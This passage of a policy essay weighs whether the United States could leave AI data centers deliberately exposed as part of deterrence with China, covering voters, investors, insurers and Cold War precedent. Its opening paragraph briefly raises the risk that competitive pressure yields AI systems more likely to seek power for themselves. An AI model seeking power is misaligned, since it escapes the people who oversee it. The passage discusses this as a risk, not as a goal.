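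Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum discuss the possibility that several years of stable deterrence would make AI less safe. To stay competitive, each state would want systems that strongly favored its own side and policed its rivals, and such systems might be more likely to seek power for themselves. A slowdown would then give safety researchers more time but also encourage governments to build more dangerous AI.

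### Telling citizens, investors and insurers

No government is known to have announced that it will deliberately leave its AI sites exposed, and policy advice in 2026 has mostly favored protecting them. The American Security Project's *Securing U.S. AI Infrastructure* (2026) notes that American data centers are not officially designated as critical infrastructure, a status that triggers federal coordination on security. It treats keeping them running through attacks and accidents as nationally important. Rajic (2026), in *Data Is Physical; Its Security Must Be, Too*, urges policymakers to consider protecting the buildings themselves. A government that followed this advice would find it hard to promise China that the buildings would stay easy to bomb.

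Voters may blame their government if a data center burns because officials decided against defenses that would have worked. Americans did accept being left open to attack during the Cold War. In 1972, the Senate voted 88 to 2 to approve the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which left American cities exposed to Soviet missiles. A few years earlier, residents of several cities had protested against plans to put nuclear-armed interceptors near their homes. But the country gave up little protection, because no defense of that period could have stopped a full Soviet attack.

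Investors would want to know how much the policy could cost them. A 1 percent chance each year of losing a $30 billion campus is an expected loss of $300 million a year. Companies listed on American stock exchanges have to disclose serious risks, so they would find it hard to keep secret a formal promise to leave their sites exposed. The Council on Foreign Relations notes that customers in the Gulf may demand assurances that attacks won't disrupt their services again, which no cloud company can reasonably give.

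Ordinary property insurance usually excludes war, and the cost of insuring assets in the Gulf has risen. A government that wanted AI sites to stay exposed could promise to pay for the damage, much as the United States shares the cost of insured losses from terrorism. At $300 million a year, the promise would cost as much as an underground shell, which adds $4 billion, after about 13 years. But money wouldn't immediately replace scarce chips, and taxpayers might object to compensating a wealthy company for an attack that their government had made easier.

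The simplest answer to these objections is to leave the sites unhardened without announcing it as a policy. Most data centers already stand above ground without air defenses because that is cheaper and faster, and nobody has had to justify it as foreign policy. Following Hendrycks and Khoja's advice to avoid protections that look like a drastic escalation doesn't require an announcement either. Delaney suggests that if the United States slowed down under pressure, it could cite its own worries about safety instead of admitting that China had forced it to. A formal treaty would be harder to keep quiet, and opponents could portray it as giving in to blackmail.

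A policy of quietly leaving AI sites exposed might not last beyond the first attack. Within about six months of Iran's strikes on Amazon's data centers, the UAE was considering blast-resistant concrete and additional backup power and cooling for its own project. Daniel Benaim, who handled Arabian Peninsula policy in the Biden administration, told reporters that hardening critical infrastructure was imperative. If a Chinese strike destroyed an American campus, the president would face similar pressure and would have to justify leaving the replacement just as easy to hit.
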